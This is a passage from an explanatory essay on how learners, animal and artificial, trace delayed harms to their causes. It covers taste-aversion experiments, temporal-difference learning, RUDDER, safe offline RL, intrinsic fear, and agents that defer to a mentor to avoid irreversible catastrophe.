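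The experiment shows how a learner can cope with a need it has never had before. Learning alone would not have been enough, since the rats had never found that salt could relieve a shortage. An innate liking for salt would not have been enough either, since they could not have inherited any knowledge of the lever. But the result doesn't show that the learning part of the brain starts out blank, because an innate appetite could steer a learner that has many other biases just as well.

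### Squirrels and zebras

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known defender of general methods in AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error, and that what humans share with other animals matters more than what sets them apart. He thought that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He contrasted animal learning with large language models, which he said learn from text what a person would write, not what happens as a result of their own actions.

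He distrusted built-in knowledge for two reasons. First, AI methods that relied on human knowledge had repeatedly lost to methods that used more computation and experience. Second, the world is too big for anyone to anticipate the particular people, places and tasks that a learner will meet, so the learner has to learn about them as it goes.

Sutton told Patel that a reinforcement learner can have prior knowledge, because rewards show whether that knowledge was right. He objects to copying the knowledge from people. He also said that nothing in the standard training method for neural networks makes them generalise well, and that when they do, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked. Choosing a design in this way gives the learner an inductive bias. Sutton also saw a great advantage in one AI system being able to learn about the world once and pass the result to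 its copies, which would not have to repeat the process as every child does. Each copy would start with that knowledge, so for the copy it would be innate.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that squirrels are a poor example of learning from scratch. He gave the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement learner with no prior knowledge would begin by twitching its muscles at random, and a foal that did this could not keep up with its mother. He concluded that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest adjusts something powerful that was already there. Evolution produced this starting point in an "outer loop" around each animal's life.

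Karpathy described training on internet text as "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a program a starting point for reinforcement learning. He offered it as one possible solution and still thought that AI researchers could take ideas from animals. In a later post, *The space of minds*, he added that evolution had equipped animals with ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust, under conditions in which failure at any task could mean death. Language models don't develop under that pressure.

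In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview a few weeks after the one with Sutton, Patel objected that training on text supplies knowledge, whereas evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, because the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. Karpathy largely agreed about the genome, but he thought that models trained on text learn both facts and general procedures for solving problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the procedures, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge.

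The zebra is good evidence of innate ability, but a foal could be born able to run and still have to learn about every danger by experience. For harm, the newborn rats that connected illness with taste are a better example, and they support a position between the two men's. The rats learned from experience, as Sutton says animals do. But if they had begun with no preference among cues, they could not have learned from one illness whether to avoid the saccharin or the cardboard.

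### Same algorithm, same settings, same behaviour

General learners could be alike in their algorithms, in the settings of those algorithms, or in how they end up behaving. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence about one kind of similarity as evidence about another.

Learners clearly behave differently, and few people ever denied it. Skinner said so on the same page where he claimed that his three records were interchangeable. Even two animals with identical algorithms and settings will behave differently if their experience differs. For example, quail that had drunk blue water for sixteen days did not learn to avoid it, while other quail did. Similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared algorithm either, because a bird born avoiding blue water and a bird that learned to avoid it after one illness may be impossible to tell apart by how they drink.

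The findings on preparedness refute the claim that the settings are the same. The double dissociation in rats shows that, contrary to equipotentiality, how readily animals of a single species learn depends on the particular pair of cue and harm. The evidence that settings differ between species is a little weaker, since rats and quail also differ in their senses. But the fruit flies show that selection can change what a population learns most readily, whether it changes which cues the flies notice or which outcomes they connect with those cues.

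Whether the algorithm is the same remains open. Blocking, extinction and the effects of familiarity are what one would expect if rats learn about poison and shock by a common rule. The neurons that fire again when a mouse falls ill don't rule this out, because a specialized circuit can carry out a general rule. Better evidence against a common rule would be a kind of learning that it couldn't reproduce under any settings. The result with almond-scented water was a candidate until Durlach and Rescorla explained it by two ordinary associations.

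Sutton could therefore be right that all animals learn by common principles, and Karpathy could be right that much of their ability to learn comes from evolution, because evolution may have shaped the settings of a shared algorithm. A program could run the same algorithm as a rat and still poison itself many more times before it learned what to avoid, if it initially treated lights and sounds as equally likely as tastes to signal poison.

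## Can a reinforcement learner trace a delayed penalty back to its cause?

Rats can learn from an illness that comes hours after a meal because their memory for tastes lasts and they associate illness with few other things. A program has neither advantage unless a designer builds it in. AI researchers have mostly looked instead for general methods that should work for any kind of outcome after any delay.

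### Two ways to learn a value

In Monte Carlo learning, a program waits until the end of an episode, which is one complete run of a task. It then adds up the discounted rewards and penalties that followed an act to get the return. The program estimates the act's value by averaging the returns from all the episodes in which it took that act.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, the program compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next step:

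$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one update moves the estimate. Like Rescorla and Wagner's rule, this one updates estimates using prediction error. But the error now also depends on the estimated value of the next state, so an action can lose value because it leads to a state with a low estimate, before any penalty arrives.

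### A poisoned drink

Suppose a program starts each episode by choosing a red drink or a blue one. The red drink gives an immediate reward of 4, but it contains a poison that causes a penalty of 10 a hundred steps later. The blue drink has no effect. On each of the hundred steps, the program's other actions earn it +1 or −1 at random, whichever drink it chose. On average, an episode is worth −6 with the red drink and 0 with the blue one.

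Discounting can make the red drink the better choice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty of 10 is multiplied by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, which reduces it to 3.7, less than the reward of 4. The same happens at any discount factor below about 0.991. An engineer can test for this by giving the program correct value estimates. If it still chooses red, discounting explains the choice. If it switches to blue, it had failed to trace the penalty to its cause.

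Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same shrinkage for late successes. Their programs must reach a goal with a minimum probability while avoiding unsafe areas. A success after $T$ steps adds only $\gamma^T$ to the estimated probability of success, so a program that always succeeds after a hundred steps appears to succeed 37% of the time. They write that the effect "cannot be eliminated by tuning $\gamma$ alone", and correct for it by dividing the estimate by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs. They did not apply the correction to late penalties, which shrink in the same way. For harm, a designer could also leave out discounting, or limit the probability of harm instead of subtracting a penalty from the rewards.

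If the program doesn't discount ($\gamma = 1$), it has good reason to avoid the red drink, but it still has to learn this. With one-step temporal-difference updates, the first poisoning changes only the estimate for the hundredth step. The second changes the estimate for the ninety-ninth, because the step after it now looks bad. The penalty moves back one step each time, so it can't affect the estimate for the red drink before the 101st poisoning. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that each step back multiplies the penalty's first effect on an estimate by the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the 101st poisoning lowers the value of the red drink by only $10^{-100}$. The program would need roughly 1,000 poisonings before the penalty outweighed the reward of 4. It could manage with fewer if it stored its episodes and replayed them repeatedly, because the updates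 can reuse old poisonings.

Whole-episode returns assign the penalty to the drink at once, but they also assign it every other reward in the episode. The total of the hundred random rewards has a standard deviation of 10, as large as the penalty. If the program tries each drink once, the red drink has the higher return about 31% of the time. To rank the drinks correctly with 95% confidence, the program has to try each about 15 times. If the random rewards were +5 or −5, it would have to try each about 380 times. One late random reward also disturbs the estimates for all the earlier acts that can lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of these estimates grows exponentially with the delay at first, and linearly later.

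### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. Each act leaves a trace with a strength of 1, which shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When a penalty arrives, the program updates its value estimate for each recent act in proportion to the act's remaining trace. At $\lambda = 0$ it updates only the estimate for the latest act, as in one-step learning, and at $\lambda = 1$ the method is essentially learning from whole episodes, with all their noise.

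At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.9$, the trace of the drink has shrunk to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, by the time the penalty arrives. The traces still help, because each poisoning moves the penalty back about ten steps instead of one. The program would need roughly 100 poisonings.

| Method | Poisonings before the red drink looks worse | If the program can't tell later which drink it took |
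|---|---|---|
| One-step updates | About 1,000 | It never learns |
| Traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ | About 100 | It never learns |
| Whole-episode returns | About 15 | About 15 |

The last column shows why the state matters. One-step updates pass the penalty back through the states in between, so those states must differ depending on which drink the program chose. If they look the same after both drinks, and the program chooses each drink half the time, it comes to estimate an average penalty of 5 for them. It then subtracts 5 from the value of both drinks, so red keeps its advantage of 4. With whole-episode returns, the program only needs a record of which drink it chose when the episode ends.

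### Moving the penalty to the act

A program could also learn to predict how an episode will turn out and put the penalty where the prediction changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced this method, called RUDDER. They train a network with a memory (an LSTM) on completed episodes to predict, at every step, the final return from what has happened so far. The difference between two successive predictions becomes the new reward for the step between them.

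In the example, a well-trained network would predict −6 as soon as the program took the red drink, so the drink would get −6 immediately. The hundredth step would get no penalty for the poison, because the network had already predicted it. The random rewards would stay where they were. The program could then learn about the drink from its immediate reward. Garcia thought disgust does something similar for rats by making the flavour itself unpleasant.

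The best policy stays the same as long as the new rewards add up to the old total in every episode, because each policy's average total is then unchanged and so is the ranking of policies. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for tasks that end and have no discounting. With discounting, moving a penalty also changes its weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving the poison's penalty from the hundredth step to the drink would raise its weight from 3.7 to 10, and blue would become the better choice. A designer might welcome that, but the program would then have a different goal.

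The proof also doesn't show that the program will find the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that this is hard to prove because the program can settle on a worse one.

The network can also attribute the penalty to the wrong step. Suppose a warning light comes on when the program takes the red drink and stays on until the penalty. The network could predict the penalty perfectly from the light at the last step, without using the drink. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They reduce it by giving the network the changes between successive steps instead of the full state, so that its input shows the light coming on but not staying on. One-step learning needs a record of the drink in the state, such as this light, but the same record can lead RUDDER to the wrong step.

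One of their tests closely resembles the example. The program makes one choice at the start, and then random events add to or subtract from a reward that it receives only at the end. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the program reliably made the better choice.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Whole-episode returns | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
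| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

The delay makes almost no difference to RUDDER. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that its advantage over Q-learning, a kind of temporal-difference learning, grows exponentially with the delay, but in these figures it grows more slowly. Doubling the delay multiplies the episodes Q-learning needs by about 2.6, whereas with exponential growth that factor would rise with each doubling. RUDDER still needed more than 3,000 episodes to settle on one of two actions. If one of them were poisonous, the program might have chosen it a thousand times or more during those episodes.

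RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games. It learned faster than a standard method on 32 of them and finished with a higher score on 29, with the largest gains in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help when rewards come promptly, that it works poorly on very long sequences, and that it can produce spurious rewards. A spurious penalty could teach the program to avoid something harmless, as Seligman learned to avoid sauce béarnaise.

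*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that divide up the return in other ways. One assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the episode's total. Another gives every step an equal share. By itself this wouldn't make the red drink easier to identify, because it shrinks the penalty and the noise by the same factor. A third fits the total using only a random sample of the steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

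A program can also use memory to skip the steps in between. In Temporal Value Transport, the program stores its experiences and can look them up later. When it looks up an earlier moment while estimating how well things are going, the method adds the current estimate to the earlier moment's reward. This loosely resembles how a mouse's neurons for a flavour fire again when the mouse falls ill. The method works only if the program looks up the right moment. The added rewards also don't have to cancel out over the episode, so the best policy may change, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out.

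### When the program learns only that something went wrong

All of those tests used rewards. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applied RUDDER to penalties. The program learns from recorded runs, and a supervisor stopped each run that became unsafe. Each recording has only one label, safe or unsafe, and doesn't identify the earlier act that led to the trouble.

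The method has three stages:

1. The supervisor labels each episode, giving it a cost of 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and cuts the unsafe ones off at the first unsafe step.
2. A network learns to predict the final cost from the episode so far. Each step's cost is the change in this prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the label.
3. A standard algorithm learns a policy from the recordings, aiming for high reward while keeping the average cost within a budget.

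For example, if the network's predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the episode turns out to be unsafe, the steps get costs of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. The last cost includes a correction of 0.1.

The correction keeps the best policy the same however badly the network predicts. This holds even for a network that always predicts 0, but such a network would leave the whole penalty on the last step and so provide no benefit. The proof also adds up penalties without discounting, while the algorithm in the third stage discounts them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover what the program learns.

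Gelo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using 5,000 recorded episodes for each. In one, a car had to drive fast on a highway without coming too close to other vehicles. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a dangerous region. They report that the method cut the rate of violations to roughly a fifth. On the highway, it did better than two other programs, one trained on the raw labels and the other on a classifier's guesses about which steps were dangerous. It also held up better when they moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps or mislabeled a fifth of the episodes.

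Redistribution also made the program predict danger earlier, with the predicted cost rising gradually as the car approached traffic. With the raw labels, the predicted cost was high only where the car was about to violate the safety distance. The car's reward after redistribution was not significantly lower than that of a program that ignored safety ($p = 0.35$), but the comparison used only a few training runs and could have missed a moderate drop in reward.

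The program caused no new harm while learning, but it learned from recordings of earlier programs that had caused harm. Gelo and colleagues had trained those programs to pursue reward without regard for safety, and the programs often crashed on the highway. The method also needs recordings of safe behaviour, since it can't learn a good alternative from crashes alone. It can handle only one kind of violation at a time.

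### Labels for whole runs

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) give their program even less information about when things went wrong. Each run is labelled only as acceptable or unacceptable, sometimes with further labels at checkpoints. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the labels show only that it became unacceptable somewhere in between.

A network assigns each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to get the probability that the run is still acceptable:

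$$P(\text{acceptable}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

The network adjusts the factors until these probabilities fit the labels. A step with factor $p_t$ gets a penalty of $-\ln p_t$. For example, factors of 1, 0.98, 0.1 and 1 multiply to a probability of 0.098 and give penalties of 0, 0.02, 2.3 and 0, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total. To make at least 90% of its runs acceptable, the program keeps its average total penalty per run below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105.

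No factor can be greater than 1, so a later step can never make a run more acceptable. This assumes that a violation is irreversible, which fits a robot that has fallen into a canal but not one that spills water and then mops it up.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks. In each task, the simulator added up a cost during each run, and a run became unacceptable when its total passed 25. The program was given neither the cost nor the limit. With 1,000 labelled runs, it learned policies whose average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit on ten. Safety sometimes reduced the reward. On a task with a walking robot, the program earned a reward of about 1,660, compared with about 2,680 for a program that was given the cost.

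Wrong labels did more damage on some tasks than on others. When Low and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, the average cost for a hopping robot rose from 18 to 49. It ended just above 25 for two other robots and stayed well below 25 for a fourth. They also ran a small test in which a human judge labelled 100 runs in each of three repetitions according to whether a simulated robot fell over. In 30 test runs per method, the robot then stayed up 67% of the time, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods.

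These figures describe the finished policies. The program needed examples of unacceptable runs to learn what was unacceptable, and it produced many of them itself.

### Late harm and late news

In most of these tests, the harm happens promptly but the learner is told about it late. Low and colleagues' simulator adds to the cost as the robot misbehaves but hides this from the learner. Their method tends to assign the most blame close to the moment when the hidden cost passes the limit. This works well for finding when a run went wrong, but in the drinks example it would point to the hundredth step. On Gelo and colleagues' highway, some actions do cause trouble a little later, but the danger grows visibly as the car approaches, which links the action to the trouble.

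Reward experiments often have the same limitation. In *SpikeCredit*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a program on four simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, but the program received only the total at the end. It uses a spiking neural network, whose units build up charge and fire in brief pulses. A second network uses the traces left by this activity to divide the total among the steps.

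Yu and colleagues point out that the final total can't determine the shares, since many different divisions add up to it. They therefore guide the division with cues from the robot's body: its current state, how that state is changing, and how much effort it is using. A four-legged robot reached an average score of 1,670 with these cues and 193 without them. The most important cue for that robot was its forward speed, which also accounts for much of the task's reward. The cues are thus a useful bias for learning to walk, but they would help little with a poison that didn't affect how the robot moved.

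RUDDER's small tasks separate causes from their effects by many steps, but they use rewards rather than penalties. None of the three more recent methods has been tested on a penalty that follows its cause after a long series of unrelated events, which is the problem a poisoned rat faces.

### What the remedies assume

Every remedy has its own biases. Eligibility traces give more credit to recent acts. RUDDER and related methods favour causes that a network can recognise when they happen again, so the program needs some record of the cause. If a robot's log contains its movements but not what it drank, a network trained on the log can't attribute a penalty to the drink. With a memory, the program still has to observe the drink, but only once per episode.

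These methods also learn what is correlated with harm, which may not be its cause. Gelo and colleagues say that their method identifies risky situations, not necessarily the acts that make them risky. Suppose a car comes round a bend into heavy traffic just as it changes lanes. The predicted danger jumps, and the method attributes the increase to the lane change. To separate the effect of the lane change from that of the traffic, the program would have to drive round the bend many times, sometimes changing lanes and sometimes not. When an act really is dangerous, testing it this way causes more harm.

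These biases are much more general than a rat's readiness to blame tastes for illness. They would let a program discover that lights cause illness in a world where they did. But they only work if the harm recurs. Suppose that in each episode a learner has a 50% chance of doing each of 101 things, and that it falls ill whenever it does one particular thing, while the other 100 are harmless. After $n$ episodes, about $100/2^n$ of the harmless acts will by coincidence have occurred in exactly the episodes that ended in illness. It takes ten episodes to bring this number down to 0.1. If the learner suspects only tastes, and only three of the harmless acts involve a taste, it takes five.

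In this example, the narrow bias saves only five episodes, and the learner would be ill in about half of them. That hardly justifies building the bias into a program that runs in a simulator, but it matters much more to an animal that may not survive a second dose. After one illness, a learner that suspects every kind of act still has about fifty harmless acts to rule out, while one that suspects only tastes has one or two.

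## How much harm must a learner without prior knowledge suffer?

A learner may take a long time to discover a harm, even one with an obvious cause, if the harm is rare. Suppose an act does harm once in 1,000 tries, at random, and the learner recovers every time. Its chance of getting through $n$ tries unharmed is $0.999^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, it has to keep trying until this falls to 5%:

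$$0.999^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

As a rule of thumb, the number of tries a learner needs is 3 divided by the probability of harm. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tries, the learner would need about 30,000.

A rare harm takes longer to discover, but a learner that gives up the act after the first harm still suffers only one. Suppose each try earns a reward of 1 and the harm occurs about once in 1,000 tries. If the penalty for the harm is 100, the learner gains about 900 over 1,000 tries and should carry on even after the first harm. If the penalty is 5,000, it loses about 4,000 over the same number of tries. Until the first harm, the learner can't tell which case it is in, because both give the same rewards.

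Harms add up when there are many separate dangers. Suppose fifty kinds of mushroom are poisonous and nothing visible sets them apart from the edible kinds. A learner with no other source of information has to eat each poisonous kind at least once before it can avoid them all. But if all the poisonous kinds have white gills and the edible ones don't, a few illnesses may be enough to teach it to avoid every poisonous kind.

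*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from 1988 to make this precise. The Littlestone dimension of a set of possible rules is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing which cases the learner meets. If any combination of the fifty mushrooms could be poisonous, the dimension is 50. If one of 1,000 visible features marks the poisonous kinds, it is less than 10. The mistakes include refusing edible mushrooms, and the count assumes that somebody reveals the right answer each time.

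### What is a prior worth?

A learner that knows in advance what kind of thing to suspect suffers fewer harms before finding the cause, because it has fewer possible causes to rule out. As in the earlier example with 101 possible causes, each harm rules out about half of the remaining harmless candidates if each of them is present half the time. With $m$ candidates, the learner therefore needs about $\log_2 m$ harms to narrow them down to one, and three or four more to be fairly sure that one is the cause.

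A bias that shortens the list from 1,000 suspects to 10 therefore prevents between six and seven harms, and shortening it from 10 to 5 prevents only one. These reductions are small because each harm already rules out about half the remaining suspects, but that depends on the learner having varied experience. If it eats nearly the same foods every day, it will have eaten the harmless ones before most of its illnesses, so each illness rules out few of them.

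| Suspects | Harms needed if innocents are present half the time | Harms needed if innocents are present nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 131 |

For the learner with the monotonous diet, the bias that cuts 1,000 possible causes to 10 prevents 44 harms. If a harmless food is present every time, no number of illnesses will rule it out, and the learner has to leave it out on purpose to find out whether it causes the illness.

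Harmless episodes can also rule out possible causes. If the true cause always does harm, nothing present in a harmless episode can be the cause. But if it does harm only once in 1,000 tries, a harmless episode is almost no evidence, and the learner has to rely on the harmful ones. A prior is therefore more useful when penalties are sparse. It is also more useful when there are many unrelated dangers, because it prevents some harms from each of them. If it prevents between six and seven harms per poison, it prevents more than 300 across fifty poisons.

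These figures apply only if the true cause of the harm is among the candidates the bias leaves. If the bias has excluded it, the learner will keep being harmed while it tests the wrong candidates.

### Learners that forget

So far, the learner has remembered every harm. This holds for a program that keeps its value estimates in a table, because the entry for a dangerous state stays the same until the program visits that state again. But most tasks have too many states for a table, so programs estimate the values with a neural network. Every estimate then depends on the same weights, so training on one state can change the estimate for another.

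*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how a deep Q-network (DQN) without prior knowledge can repeat a disaster indefinitely. The network trains on a store of its own experiences. At first these include many disasters, so it learns to avoid the states that lead to them. Those states then become a tiny share of what it trains on, or drop out of the store altogether. As the network trains on other experiences, its estimates of those states' value drift until a dangerous state looks attractive again, and the network goes back to it. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the network forgets that too.

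Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and can step left or right. The reward at each step equals the player's height, but a player who steps past either end falls off. The best policy is to step right when below some point and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it began always stepping right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, its failure rate settled at a constant level.

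Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that learns to predict disaster:

1. Whenever a disaster happens, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that run as safe. The number of states it counts as dangerous is the fear radius.
2. It never discards the dangerous states. This is practical because disasters are rare.
3. It trains the second network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the dangerous ones never become a small share of the training.
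4. It subtracts the predicted danger from the target it uses to update its value estimates.

If $F(s')$ is the predicted probability of imminent disaster in the next state $s'$, and $\lambda$ is a number that sets the strength of the fear, the new target is

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

In Adventure Seeker, all the programs with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a larger fear radius. With a radius of five steps, some programs failed many times because the fear began too late to save the pole. A radius of twenty gave enough warning. Replaying disasters to the ordinary DQN more often did not help.

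On three Atari games, the programs with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the DQN did. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the reward in Seaquest may have been high enough to make the deaths worthwhile. A large enough reward can outweigh a learned fear because the fear acts only as a penalty.

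Fear can also lower reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger zones at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. In Adventure Seeker they set $\lambda$ to 40, so this bound is below 1, the largest possible loss, only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in danger zones.

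Intrinsic fear can prevent only repeated disasters, because the second network starts with random weights and needs disasters to learn from. The program must also recognize a disaster after it happens. The fear radius covers only the last few steps before a disaster, so the method works only if the cause lies within them. A program that swallowed poison a hundred steps before collapsing would learn to fear whatever it did just before the collapse.

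More recent programs also learn to predict danger. The penalty networks of Gelo and colleagues and of Low and colleagues learn from labels on whole runs, so they don't need a fixed radius. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) develops fear as a reward that the agent generates itself. It draws on biology, where memories of earlier encounters influence an animal's fear and the frontal lobe can reduce it. All of these methods address dangers that the learner, or another learner whose records it can use, has survived or can face again in a new run.

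### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

A learner may not be able to learn from an irreversible mistake. Most proofs about reinforcement learners exclude such mistakes. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter work out what happens when they are possible.

They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal. Let $V^*$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position, and let $V^\pi$ be the value of what the agent actually does. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

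$$V^* - V^\pi \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any precision. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close the gap on average over time.

This standard is lenient in that it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it acts as well as the trap allows. But it is also demanding, because the agent has to succeed in every computable environment, including very strange ones.

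The theorem concerns any event, such as the agent's destruction. It assumes that the agent's prospects never approach perfection, meaning the highest possible reward from then on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this the No Heaven assumption. Under it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if situations keep recurring in which some fixed plan would bring it about with at least some minimum probability. The argument can be put in five steps:

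1. Take any plan, such as jumping off a cliff, and any situation that keeps recurring, such as standing on one. Suppose the agent carries out the plan only ten times in its whole existence.
2. There is another computable environment that is identical to the real one until the eleventh jump. After that jump, the agent receives the highest possible reward forever.
3. An agent that stops after ten jumps makes the same observations in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
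4. In the second environment, it forever passes up a perfect future that is one jump away. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there. The same holds for any other finite number of jumps, so an asymptotically optimal agent must go on jumping without end.
5. If each jump has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $N$ jumps is at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which approaches zero.

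With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is the calculation from the start of the section. In 3,000 tries, a learner has a 95% chance of discovering the rare harm, which is also its chance of dying if the harm is fatal.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call incapacitation. They compare it to a mental hospital that keeps pens away from patients. A person with no means of self-harm has usually lost the means to do many other things. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents: destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

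One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action it currently estimates will earn the most reward or hands control to a mentor, who might be a human. It hands over control more often when it estimates that it would learn more from observing the mentor's actions and their results.

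Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for a range of policies the mentor might have, and updates these by Bayes' rule. Because it can gain only a finite amount of information, the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. By then it can predict accurately what following the mentor would earn, so it will not keep doing something worse. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor, and possibly more.

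This is a much weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, and it doesn't ensure safety. Mentee may still destroy itself while doing what it wrongly believes is best. It is also an idealized agent that a computer can only approximate.

An approximation of Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, while others were traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, although it handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The mentor was poor at finding rewards, so nearly all of its value came from avoiding traps.

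A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this is better if the mentor can recognize danger as it arises. But they point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize it as dangerous. The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by taking an action in a state only if it has seen its advisor take that action there. This is possible only if there are few enough states for the agent to encounter the same ones again.

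### How often must a learner ask?

In most real tasks, a learner never sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore studied in 2024 whether an agent could ask for help less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

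Their first result is that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 sections, either of two actions may be the safe one in each, and knowing the answer for one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks a few hundred times has to guess in nearly all of them. If it takes a million steps and guesses wrong on half, and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.5}$, or 4 in a million.

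Their positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The second, called local generalization, is that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a 3.1 mm spot as well. At each step, the agent then proceeds as follows:

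1. It chooses an action using the candidate policies that have best matched the mentor so far.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving its choice among the candidates.

Learning limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much harm each difference can do. Under the bound, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero as runs get longer, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. Total risk can fall because the agent knows the run's length beforehand and, for longer runs, requires a situation to be more familiar before it acts without asking.

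The improvement can be extremely slow when $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, is large. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on added risk is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ for a run of $T$ steps. Reducing this bound to a tenth requires a run 1,000 times as long if $n$ is 1, and $10^{21}$ times as long if $n$ is 10. The share of steps on which the agent asks also falls slowly. With $n = 10$, making the run a million times longer lowers the bound on this share by only about 28%.

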